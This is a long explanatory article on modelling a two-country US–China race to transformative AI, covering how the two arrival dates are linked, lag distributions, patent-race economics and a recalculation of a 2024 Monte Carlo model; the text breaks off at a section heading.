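# Modelling a two-country AI race: how the leader's timeline constrains the rival's

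## Two countries, two arrival dates: the quantities to be forecast

A model of a two-country AI race combines a forecast of when each country will have transformative AI with an assumption about how the two dates are related. In practice the rivals are the United States and China, with the United States ahead. Such models matter mostly for policy, because whether the leader can safely slow down depends on how far behind the follower is and what the follower would do in the meantime.

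Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a higher bar than it sounds, because human well-being and empowerment changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death or the two world wars. Muehlhauser makes this comparison in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, using six measures he charted across recorded history for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

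A timeline, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the date when TAI arrives. People often quote only a single year, usually the median, which leaves out how widely the distribution is spread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also describes the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but the 80% interval still stretches from 2027 to some point after 2050. The research group Epoch AI reviewed earlier forecasts and summarised each as one distribution over arrival dates. One distribution is enough to forecast when the world gets TAI, but forecasting a two-country race involves two arrival dates, one for each country.

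### Why two timelines are not enough

Comparing a separate timeline for each country is not enough, because the two timelines don't determine which arrival dates occur together. Suppose the leader gets TAI in either 2030 or 2034, with even odds, and the follower gets it in either 2031 or 2035, also with even odds. Both timelines are complete, but the leader's 2030 date could still go with either of the follower's dates. The table gives three possibilities, with the leader's date first in each pair.

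| How the dates go together | 2030 and 2031 | 2030 and 2035 | 2034 and 2031 | 2034 and 2035 | Chance that the leader is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In step | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Opposed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Each country's timeline is the same in every row, with the follower one year behind on average. Yet the leader's chance of being first falls from certainty to about 50% across the rows. A forecaster could not determine which row is right by studying each country's timeline separately.

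The rows differ in their joint distribution, which is the probability of each pair of dates. The same information can be expressed as conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Given that the leader gets TAI in 2030, the chance that the follower gets it in 2031 is 100% if the dates move in step, 50% if they are unrelated and zero if they are opposed. A linking rule is an assumption that supplies these probabilities by giving a distribution over the follower's arrival date for each arrival date of the leader.

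### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

"How far behind is China?" has at least three answers, in different units or under different assumptions.

The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower doing so. It is negative if the follower gets there first. The capability gap is the difference between the two countries on one date, measured on a capability scale rather than in months. On Epoch AI's index, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0 in December 2025 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a gap of 7.4 points. Epoch's figure for the average lag was seven months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now.

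The follower's lag in time can stay constant while its capability gap widens. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a capability scale that starts at 0 with the Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and reaches 1 with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, accelerating along the way because better AI does better AI research. It reaches about 0.10 after six months and 0.29 after twelve. If a follower retraces this path exactly six months late, the capability gap is about 0.10 at month 6, 0.20 at month 12 and 0.71 at month 18. An observer comparing test scores would correctly conclude that the leader was pulling ahead, even though the follower would still reach each capability level six months after the leader.

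The lag is the relevant measure for arrival dates. The lag we can measure today is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, but a race forecast needs the lag at TAI, which neither country has reached.

Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the lag. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that the American lead is about 4 to 8 months, but that China would take about a year to catch up with a halted United States. Catching up takes longer because much of China's progress comes from American work, through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and through algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halted leader stops producing new material to copy. Gan's model also contains the opposite case, in which a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because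 it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage.

### From two spreads to one probability

Let D be the follower's arrival date minus the leader's, which is the lag at TAI. The mean of D is just the difference between the two mean dates. Its spread takes a little more work:

Var(D) = s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2

s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the leader's date and the follower's date. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean. Var(D), the variance of D, is the square of D's standard deviation. The correlation, r, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two dates move together. At 1, a later date for one country always goes with a later date for the other. At 0, a later date for one goes with neither later nor earlier dates for the other on average, and at −1 it always goes with an earlier date.

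The toy example fits this exactly. Each country's date has a standard deviation of two years, and the rows have correlations of 1, 0 and −1. The variance of D is then 0, 8 and 16, so its standard deviation is 0, 2.8 and 4 years.

If D follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, one more step gives the chance that the leader is first:

P(leader first) = Φ(mean lag / standard deviation of D)

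Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. So the leader's chances depend on how large the expected lag is compared with the uncertainty about it.

The calculation comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone worked out how often an observer would judge one handwriting specimen better than another when the observer's impression of each varies from moment to moment. The answer depends on the average and spread of each impression and the correlation between the two.

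Suppose each country's arrival date has a standard deviation of five years and the mean lag is one year. If the two dates are uncorrelated, the leader has a 56% chance of arriving first. That chance rises to 67% with a correlation of 0.9 and 92% with a correlation of 0.99. Most fields would consider a correlation of 0.9 very strong, but here it still leaves the follower a one-in-three chance of arriving first. Most of the increase in the leader's chance comes between correlations of 0.9 and 1, so a forecast that relies on a guessed correlation is largely a guess.

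The bell curve is also a rough fit, because real timelines, including Ord's and Kokotajlo's, have a long tail towards late dates. The variance formula holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but the step with Φ assumes a bell curve. In the toy example with unrelated dates, that step gives 64% when the true figure is 75%. The error should be smaller when both countries share the same long tail, because most of the tail then cancels when one date is subtracted from the other.

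### Shared and country-specific uncertainty

A safer way to arrive at r is to ask what makes the dates uncertain in the first place. Some of it is shared uncertainty, which moves both dates together; how hard TAI is to build is the main example. The rest is country-specific uncertainty, which moves one country's date and leaves the other's alone. Write the leader's date as C + A and the follower's as C + lag + B, where C is the shared part, A and B are the country-specific parts with a mean of zero, and the lag is the average one. Subtract, and C disappears:

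D = lag + B − A

Only country-specific uncertainty affects which country is first. In the example with five-year spreads, a correlation of 0.99 means that A and B each have a standard deviation of half a year, if they are independent of each other and of C, so nearly all of the five-year spread is shared. A forecaster in that position has little idea which decade TAI will arrive in but can still be fairly confident about the order. Thurstone noticed the same effect in people judging handwriting. An observer in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, which raises the correlation between the two judgments.

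The uncertainty that both countries' arrival dates share can be much larger than the lag between them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines a version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the project has since revised. In that version, a single assumption, about whether the length of the tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That is a range of 21 years, while people measure the lag in months. But if the true trend is the slow one, it is presumably slow in both China and the United States, so knowing the parameter helps little in predicting who wins.

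Chips are the standard example of a country-specific factor. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* stressed how much computing power each country concentrates in a single project. It put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek at barely 1%, and argued that China could catch up or take the lead by pooling its chips better than the United States does. Ostrovsky's *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (2026) reports an estimate that an American export rule of January 2026 could have given Chinese companies 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than double what Chinese manufacturers expected to make that year. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the imports. Government decisions like these can move China's date much more than America's. Where the two countries compete for the same chips, such decisions can push the dates in opposite directions,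 which makes D more uncertain than it would be if the two dates were independent.

C cancels out of the lag only if it moves both dates by the same amount, so that the lag is the same whether TAI turns out to be easy or hard to build. That may well be false. Ord points out that the later TAI arrives, the more the world will have changed. By 2035, for example, export controls may have backfired and pushed China into building a strong chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. If the lag depends on when TAI arrives, uncertainty about how hard TAI is to build also creates uncertainty about who gets it first. Much of the disagreement over linking rules is about whether the lag changes in this way, and by how much.

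### First to what

This assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, says companies and governments might be racing to deploy AI across the economy, build robots, or create human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). A country with the best models could reach AGI before its rival but build robots later.

TAI is still an ambiguous milestone. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes levels of transformative change and finds that many effects people call transformative fall far short of an industrial revolution. Ord's examples of the threshold include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. The first is something a system can do,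 while the other two are effects AI has already had on the world, and they could easily arrive years apart. Defining TAI by its effects is also awkward in a race, because a country might transform its economy with AI that it rents from its rival. Most race forecasts avoid this problem by predicting when a developer in each country will have built a sufficiently capable system. This convention is reasonable, but it favours the country with the strongest laboratories over the one with the most factories or electricity.

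### What a race model can answer

Three questions recur: who is first, by how much, and what effect a delay has. Forecasters can answer the first with the probability that D is above zero, but they need the whole distribution of D to answer the second. Leads of two weeks and three years both count as wins, but they would leave a government with very different options.

The effect of a delay is harder to forecast, because even a perfect joint distribution of the arrival dates does not determine it. Suppose the leader expects TAI in 2032 and the follower in 2033, and the leader decides to wait two years. If the dates are correlated only because both countries face the same technical problem, the follower still arrives in 2033 and wins by a year. If they are correlated because the follower copies the leader, the follower may slip to 2035 and the leader stays ahead. Both explanations can produce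 the same joint distribution, so modellers have to assume what causes the correlation before they can estimate the effect of a pause.

There are several main ways to relate the two countries' arrival dates. One is to forecast each country separately, as a 2024 Monte Carlo model did by simulating many random cases and counting the outcomes. Another is to set the follower's date at the leader's date plus a lag, and a variant makes the lag less certain the further the date is from now. Some forecasters instead derive the lag from computing power, so that it depends on when TAI arrives. The last approach assumes that the leader's progress brings the follower's date forward through diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader through publication, distillation, hiring or theft.

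## The view that each country gets its own separate forecast

The simplest rule is to treat the two countries' timelines as independent. A forecaster estimates separately when the United States and China will each have TAI, and learning one date would not change the estimate of the other.

Secrecy is one reason to think separate forecasts might be right. A government that expects TAI to decide the balance of power has good reason to hide its best work, and a rival can't copy or respond to work it can't see. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models firms that learn of each other's research only after a delay. The delay lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond. As the delay shrinks to zero, even a tiny head start makes the follower give up.

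The two countries might also take different technical routes. A dead end for one would then not necessarily delay the other, and a late starter could finish first. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which challenged the Human Genome Project as the underdog in 1998 and completed a draft of the human genome first, in 2000.

The two countries also face different obstacles, such as China's shortage of chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, much of the uncertainty about China's timeline is about a political decision Beijing has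 not yet made.

These are all good reasons to expect a lot of country-specific uncertainty. But the forecasts are independent only if there is no shared uncertainty at all. That would require either that forecasters already know how hard TAI is to build, or that building it is a different problem in each country.

### Patent races

Economists used independent arrival dates long before anyone applied them to AI. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models identical firms competing to make one invention. Each firm's research spending gives it a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date wins the whole prize.

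The completion dates in this model are independent and exponentially distributed, so each firm has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of success per unit of time for a firm that has not yet succeeded. The mean wait is one divided by the hazard rate, so a rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of ten years.

Call the two hazard rates hA and hB. The chance that B is still working at time t is e^(−hB·t), and the chance that A finishes in a short interval around t is hA·e^(−hA·t) times the length of the interval. Multiply the two, add up over all possible times, and the result is

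P(A first) = hA / (hA + hB)

If the mean wait is 10 years for A and 11 for B, their hazard rates are 0.1 and about 0.091 per year, and A has a 52% chance of being first. That chance depends only on the ratio of the rates, so a one-year advantage raises it more when the waits are short. Mean waits of 2 and 3 years give A a 60% chance. For a 90% chance, A needs nine times B's hazard rate, for example a mean wait of 10 years against B's 90.

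Because the model's hazard rates are constant, the loser is no closer to success when the winner finishes than it was at the start. B still has an average wait of 11 years if A wins, and A has 10 if B wins. The average gap between the two arrivals is therefore about 10.5 years, even though the mean dates are only one year apart.

Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) kept the same arrival process but changed when firms pay for research. In Loury's version, a firm pays for all its research at the start, and each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows. When firms pay as they go until one succeeds, more rivals lead each firm to spend more. The formula for who wins stays the same, but its hazard rates depend on spending, which depends on the competition. So even in these models, a forecaster could not work out A's date without considering B, because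 the dates are independent only once spending is fixed.

Later economists doubted that any of this described a race. Fudenberg and colleagues pointed out that no firm in such a model can pull ahead, because past research has no effect on the current chance of success. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, made the same complaint, calling such models "not really models of races at all". Doraszelski replaced the constant hazard rate with one that also rises with a firm's accumulated knowledge, and found that the follower eventually works harder than the leader. The genome race partly fits this pattern, since the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's challenge. This example of an underdog winning therefore also shows one competitor's date moving because of the other's.

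Independence itself is easier to relax. Vickers added a parameter, ρ, for how closely the competitors' technical uncertainties are related:

P(A first) = hA^ρ / (hA^ρ + hB^ρ)

When ρ is 1, this is the old formula. As ρ rises, the faster competitor's probability of winning approaches 1. The thesis's measure of correlation is (ρ − 1)/ρ, which runs from 0 to 1 and is not the same as the r used earlier. The table shows the formula's results for mean waits of 10 and 11 years.

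| Correlation parameter | Chance that A is first | Mean wait until the first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 5.2 years |
| 0.5 | 55% | 7.4 years |
| 0.9 | 72% | 9.7 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years |

Each country's own forecast is the same in every row. The last column helps check whether independence is plausible. With independent dates, adding a second country cuts the expected wait for the world's first TAI almost in half. That makes sense if the two countries are trying unrelated approaches, but if they face the same technical problem, the second country mostly duplicates the first's work.

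Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace the economics of such races back to these early papers. Their own model, which they say may also apply to the United States and China, has no random arrival dates, and both competitors advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives each laboratory's arrival date from the share of its computing power that goes into research. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1 months. A logit contest then allocates the prize, so arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds but does not guarantee that it wins. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the chance of winning depends on the frontrunner's lead in capability and on how uncertain the technology is. These last two models do not derive the uncertainty about the winner from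 two separate timelines, so the problem of how to pair timelines does not arise.

### A simulation with two separate timelines

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, July 2024) began the explicit discussion of how to pair the American and Chinese timelines. Its pseudonymous writer was frustrated by arguments over whether pausing AI would let China win, and wanted people to put numbers on their claims. The post's arrival dates are now of interest for the method behind them, not as a forecast.

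The American timeline is a mixture of two bell curves. The date has a 70% chance of coming from a curve with a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years, and a 30% chance of coming from one with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 20 years. This roughly matches a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had moved her median from 2052 to 2037. niplav thought China was only about a year behind, so gave the Chinese timeline the same mixture with both means one year later.

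The model compares three policies for the United States: racing, leaving China to build TAI alone, and trying to persuade China to join an international project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed this project, a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, under a global moratorium on everyone else. Values are on a scale where extinction is 0 and a future led by the international project averages 1.

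| Who builds TAI | Mean chance of catastrophe | Mean value if there is none | Standard deviation of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, racing | 10% | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| China, racing | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| China, with the US not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

These are one person's judgments. niplav gave China a higher catastrophe risk because he or she thought concern about keeping AI under human control had less influence there. The risk is lower without a race because niplav assumed China would then slow down and take more care. niplav still valued a future led by China fairly highly, partly because which country holds power during a transition might not matter much in the long run. The 10% risk for an American win is far below the author's own estimate of about 55%.

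Monte Carlo simulation gave these results:

| Policy | Mean value | Median value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.123 |
| Don't race | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.161 |
| Seek a project, 10% chance of success | 0.748 | 0.763 | not printed |
| Seek a project, 20% chance of success | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.141 |

Racing beat not racing, which surprised the author. Seeking an international project was better than racing if it had a 20% chance of success, but not if it had a 10% chance. One printed listing labels the race result "non_race_val", so a reader working from the code could easily swap the first two rows.

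The inputs show which way round they go. An American win is worth 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average and a Chinese win 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. If p is the chance that the United States is first, then

Value of racing = 0.855·p + 0.64·(1 − p)

With independent draws, p is 53% and this comes to about 0.755. The value of not racing is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.722. By the same arithmetic, the international project overtakes racing at a success chance of about one in eight. The post's headline threshold of 20% is just the higher of the two values niplav tried.

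### What independent draws do to a one-year lead

The simulation draws an American date and a Chinese date separately, and the country with the earlier date wins. Each timeline has an early and a late component, so there are four possible combinations. In each, the lag follows a bell curve, with a variance given by the earlier formula with r set to 0. For instance, when both dates come from early components, the mean lag is 1 year and the standard deviation is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 years. The chance that the United States is first is Φ(1/7.1), or 56%.

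| American date | Chinese date | Share of cases | Mean lag (years) | Standard deviation of lag (years) | US first | Average gap, whoever wins (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 49% | 1 | 7.1 | 56% | 5.7 |
| Early | Late | 21% | 26 | 20.6 | 90% | 28.0 |
| Late | Early | 21% | −24 | 20.6 | 12% | 26.5 |
| Late | Late | 9% | 1 | 28.3 | 51% | 22.6 |
| All cases | | 100% | 1 | 23.2 | 53% | 16.3 |

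The author meant to describe a race in which the United States leads by a year, but in the simulation the two countries have nearly equal chances of winning, and the loser arrives about 16 years after the winner on average. Changing the lead hardly helps, because with these timelines and independent draws, China would have to be about 30 years behind before the American chance of being first reached 90%.

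Most of the 16-year average gap comes from the two middle combinations, where one country gets an early date and the other a late one, which make up 42% of the cases. If both countries always drew from the same component, but still drew their dates separately within it, the average gap would fall to about 11 years and the American chance of winning would rise only to 54%. Each component is so wide that two separate draws from it usually land years apart.

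The post reports a mean of about 2044 for the American timeline and about 2043 for the Chinese one, although the Chinese timeline is supposed to be a year later. niplav noticed this and could not explain it. The exact American mean is 0.7 × 2035 + 0.3 × 2060 = 2042.5, and the exact Chinese mean is 2043.5, so the inputs have the correct one-year difference. The reported American mean is about a year and a half too high. With a million draws, chance would move it by only a few hundredths of a year, so the error must have come from the code or the write-up.

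niplav did see the deeper problem and said so in the post. Part of each timeline's spread is shared uncertainty about which world we live in, for example whether training TAI takes as much computation as a brain performs while it develops or as much as the whole of evolution did. Comparing a random American date with a random Chinese date treats these worlds as interchangeable. The United States can draw its date from a world where TAI is cheap while China draws from one where it is enormously expensive, and the simulation counts the pair as a single race. As the post acknowledges, the gap between the dates then comes out larger than a real lead would be.

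According to the post, how the two countries' dates are paired might affect the outcome slightly. That is fair for the choice between racing and not racing, since racing comes out ahead whenever the American chance of winning is above about 38%. But the pairing matters much more when racing is compared with the international project. If the United States were certain to keep its one-year lead, racing would be worth 0.855 instead of 0.755, and the project would need a success chance of about 52% to beat it, up from one in eight. The two calculations use the same catastrophe risks and values and differ only in how the dates are paired.

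Drawing the two countries' dates independently also makes the first arrival of TAI earlier. The earlier of the two simulated dates has a mean of about 2034.9, more than seven years before the mean of either country's timeline. niplav used this earlier date when considering how many extra years people would have before TAI if the United States did not race. China's timeline in that case has a mean of about 2047.5, which is almost 13 years after the mean first arrival but only 5 years after the American mean in a race. More than half of the apparent delay therefore comes from drawing the dates independently.

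An effective chip embargo could open a gap of 16 years between the two countries, and so could a Chinese decision to stay out of the race or a breakthrough that stayed secret for a very long time. But a forecaster who thinks one of these is plausible can add a delay to China's date, with its own probability and length, and still give both countries the same uncertainty about how hard TAI is to build. After a reader objected to drawing the two dates independently, niplav revised the model so that China's date depended on the American one.

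## The view that the follower's date is the leader's date plus a lag

The reader who objected to niplav's separate draws suggested drawing the American date from its timeline and adding a lag to get the Chinese date. The lag was normally distributed, with a mean of one year and a standard deviation of one year. The reader thought this was still inaccurate, though better than two unrelated dates, and niplav agreed.

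Written out, the rule is

F = L + D

L is the leader's arrival date, F is the follower's, and D is the lag. The rule assumes that D has the same distribution whatever L turns out to be.

This rule derives China's timeline from the American one by adding a year and a small amount of uncertainty, so China's date needs no separate forecast. If the simulation draws 2031 for the United States, China's date has a 68% chance of falling between 2031 and 2033. If it draws 2070, the same range is 2070 to 2072. The simulation never produces a world where TAI is cheap for one country and enormously expensive for the other.

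### The correlation that the rule implies

Only uncertainty about the lag makes it uncertain who is first, because the leader's date cancels out when the two dates are compared. The range of plausible dates for the leader can span five years or fifty without changing the leader's chance of arriving first.

The correlation between the two dates follows from the rule, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess it. Call the standard deviation of the leader's date s and that of the lag sL. The two dates vary together only through L, so their covariance, which is the correlation before scaling, is s². The follower's date has a variance of s² + sL². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives

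r = s² / (s·√(s² + sL²)) = s / √(s² + sL²)

With s at 5 years and sL at 1 year, r is 5/√26, or 0.98. The American timeline in niplav's model has a standard deviation of 16.4 years, which raises r to 0.998. The two correlations are almost the same, and with this rule both give the leader an 84% chance of being first. But if a forecaster guessed 0.98 for two timelines that each had a standard deviation of 16.4 years, the lag would have a standard deviation of 3.3 years, and the leader's chance would drop to about 62%. A forecaster can much more easily make a sensible estimate of the lag than of a correlation to three decimal places.

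The rule oddly assumes that all of the leader's uncertainty is shared. If a power shortage delayed only American laboratories by a year, the rule would push China's date back a year as well, when China would probably gain on the United States. A more careful model would draw one date for the shared problem and then add separate noise for each country. If each country's noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 years, the lag still has a standard deviation of one year and the United States still has an 84% chance of being first. Each year of American delay then moves the forecast for China by 0.98 years, which is almost the same as the full year under the rule. The simplification causes larger errors when much of the uncertainty is specific to the leader. With American noise of three years in a total spread of five, the forecast for China moves by only 0.64 years.

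### The 2024 model with linked dates

The figures that follow come from recalculating niplav's model with the reader's lag added by hand, and are not niplav's own results. The recalculation keeps the original American timeline, catastrophe risks and values, and changes only how China's date is drawn.

The earlier bell-curve formula gives the chance that the United States is first:

P(US first) = Φ(1/1) = 84%

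An American win is worth 0.855 on average and a Chinese win 0.64, so

Value of racing = 0.855 × 0.841 + 0.64 × 0.159 = 0.821

An international project is worth 0.98 if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, China builds TAI without a race, which is worth 0.722. Let q be the chance of success at which trying for the project is exactly as good as racing:

0.98·q + 0.722·(1 − q) = 0.821

This gives q = 0.099/0.258, or about 38%.

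| Quantity | Separate dates | Linked dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US is first | 53% | 84% |
| Average gap, whoever wins | 16.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Mean date of the first TAI | 2034.9 | 2042.4 |
| Value of racing | 0.755 | 0.821 |
| Variance of that value | 0.123 | 0.080 |
| Success chance the project needs to match racing | 12% | 38% |

Racing already beat not racing in the original model, and linking the dates widens its advantage. The comparison with the international project changes more. A project with a 20% chance of success came out ahead of racing in 2024, but it now loses by 0.774 to 0.821. One of the two characters in the post's dialogue finds a 10% chance of success believable but 20% too high, and so would presumably not accept 38%.

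niplav agreed to make the change and asked whether it would at least reduce the variance. On these inputs, it reduces the variance by about a third, because China wins in far fewer simulation runs and the value of a Chinese win is more uncertain. Linking the dates also removes the strangely early first arrival. The first TAI now comes about a month before the American mean, since China is rarely first and usually wins by a small margin when it is. Not racing would therefore delay the first TAI by about five years on average, compared with almost thirteen in the original model.

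niplav later reported having made China's date depend on the American one, and said that the values did not change perceptibly. The reply does not state the average lag or its spread, so the inputs behind that result are unknown, and the revised model may well have used a different lag from the reader's. A very uncertain lag would produce such a result. With a mean of one year and a standard deviation of seven, for example, the United States is first 56% of the time and racing is worth 0.76, almost the same as before. Linking the dates helps the leader only if the lag itself is fairly predictable.

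### The shape of the lag

Many different distributions fit a lag of "a year, give or take a year", and only some of them allow the follower to win. The table compares four, each with a mean of one year. The first is a fixed lag. The other three have a standard deviation of one year, so they imply the same correlation between the two countries' dates.

| Lag | Leader first | Lead over 1 year | Lead over 2 years | Value of racing |
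|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one year | 100% | 0% (always exactly one year) | 0% | 0.855 |
| Normal | 84% | 50% | 16% | 0.821 |
| Lognormal | 100% | 34% | 11% | 0.855 |
| Mixture of a short and a long lag | 89% | 35% | 25% | 0.831 |

A fixed lag is mainly useful for studying some other question. Gan, for example, holds the follower six months behind in order to study how long an agreement to restrain AI could last, and adjusts the follower's own research to maintain that lag. A follower that learns nothing from the leader needs 0.71 of the leader's research capacity to stay six months behind, which in the model takes half the leader's computing power. One that copies heavily needs only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. A forecaster who sees a steady six-month lag therefore can't tell from the lag alone how much the follower depends on the leader.

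The normal distribution allows negative lags, so the follower sometimes arrives first. With the reader's numbers, this happens 16% of the time. That figure may be a side effect of choosing a symmetric curve with a standard deviation as large as its mean, rather than a considered forecast of a Chinese win. Halving the standard deviation to six months lowers the follower's chance to about 2%. Anyone who uses a normal lag should check that they believe the probability it gives to the follower.

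In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. The lag is always positive, so the follower can never win, and the distribution has a long tail of very large leads. The mean lag is one year, but half of the lags are below 0.71 years. This suits a forecaster who thinks that the follower depends on the leader's work and so can approach the leader but not pass it. The AI Futures Project defends a scenario close to this, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and tries to catch up by stealing algorithms and finished models, but never fully closes the gap. The assumption is much harder to defend in a longer forecast, because it gives zero probability to the follower winning, which many people want the forecast to assess.

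The mixture in the table has a 70% chance of a short lag, averaging 0.4 years, and a 30% chance of a long one, averaging 2.4 years. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4 years. A mixture makes sense if some decision or event will push the race one way or the other. The AI company Anthropic describes two such outcomes for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have a commanding lead because policymakers tightened controls on computing power, disrupted distillation and sped up the adoption of AI in democracies. In the other, policymakers failed to build on the lead or loosened the controls, and China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic is arguing for the controls and competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it may overstate how much depends on them. The mixture is still a natural way to express the claim, with the probability of each policy as its weight. The lags of 0.4 and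 2.4 years are only illustrative.

A mean of one year is a poor summary of that mixture, because most of the time the race is either nearly tied or not close. The chance of a lag between nine and fifteen months is about 12%, compared with about 20% for the normally distributed lag.

### How long the lead lasts

The best lag distribution for the leader depends on what it wants to do with its lead. A lognormal lag guarantees that the leader finishes first, but with only a one-in-three chance of leading by more than a year. The normal lag raises that chance to one in two, but adds a one-in-six chance of losing. In niplav's model, though, an American win is worth 0.855 whether the margin is one week or two years.

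*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* criticizes this way of scoring a race. It grants that the United States could probably reach AGI a year or at most two before China, partly because China is hardly racing. But it asks supporters of a race what they would do next, since being first achieves little if the winner stands by while its rival catches up. A supporter could reply that the leader would use the time to make its systems safe. Another reader of niplav's post similarly recommended that a country with a large lead and a short time to TAI spend the lead on reducing risk instead of trying to finish as fast as possible.

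Both positions depend on the probability of a long lead, and forecasters who agree on the winner can disagree widely about that probability. If the AI Futures Project's three to six months is treated as an 80% interval, which is a stricter reading than a scenario supports, the chance of a lead longer than a year is well under 1%. A plan that needs a year of extra safety work would then almost certainly fail. With the reader's normal lag, the same plan would have enough time in half of cases.

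### Updating on one country's arrival

If the two countries' dates are linked, news that one had built TAI would be the most important evidence available about the other's date, whereas under the separate-forecast view it would be no evidence at all.

Suppose the leader's date has a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years, and the lag is independent of that date and normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of one year. Before anyone has TAI, the follower's date has a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of 5.1 years. If the leader then develops TAI in 2030, the follower's expected date moves to 2031 and the standard deviation falls to one year.

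The observer would usually also know whether the follower had already arrived. If it hasn't, that rules out the negative lags, and the expected wait for the follower rises from 1 year to 1.29 years. The shape of the lag distribution matters more as time passes. The next table gives the expected further wait for the follower on the day the leader arrives, and a year later if the follower still hasn't arrived.

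| Lag | Expected wait when the leader arrives | Expected further wait a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one year | 1 year | The follower arrives that day |
| Normal | 1.29 years | 0.80 years |
| Lognormal | 1.00 years | 0.95 years |
| Mixture | 1.15 years | 1.24 years |

If the lag is normally distributed, a year of waiting brings the follower's expected arrival closer. With the mixture, it moves slightly further away, because the probability of the long lag rises from 34% when the leader arrives to about 87% after a year without a rival. So over the same year, a leader that believed in the mixture would become more relaxed, while one that believed in the normal distribution would become more worried.

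The inference also works in reverse. Say the follower announces TAI in 2030 and nobody outside knows whether the leader has it, perhaps because the leader's government keeps its best work secret. The expected date for the leader is then

E(L | F = f) = m + [s² / (s² + sL²)]·(f − lag − m)

Here m is the original mean of the leader's date, f is the follower's observed date, and lag is the average lag. The follower's date was six years earlier than expected, and the fraction in brackets is 25/26, so the leader's expected date moves 5.8 years earlier, from 2035 to about 2029.2. The leader's date now has a standard deviation of just under a year. There is a 78% chance that the leader already has TAI.

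That is a little below the leader's chance of being first as estimated before the news, which was 84%. An early arrival by the follower is mostly evidence that TAI was easier to build than expected, but it is also some evidence that the lag was unusually short. A late arrival has the opposite effect. If the follower had arrived in 2045, the chance that the leader already had TAI would be about 91%.

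Now suppose everyone knows that the leader does not have TAI in 2030, so the follower has won outright. Under the rule, the leader would then expect to get TAI only about seven months later. If the two dates were independent, with the same American timeline, the leader would still expect to need more than six years. A losing government that is almost level with its rival has little reason for a desperate response, but one that is six years behind faces years of exposure to a country with a decisive technology.

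None of this shows that the leader could delay the follower by deliberately arriving late, even though changing the leader's date in such a simulation moves both dates. The leader's late arrival is evidence about how hard TAI is only if that difficulty caused the delay.

### One lag for 2028 and 2045

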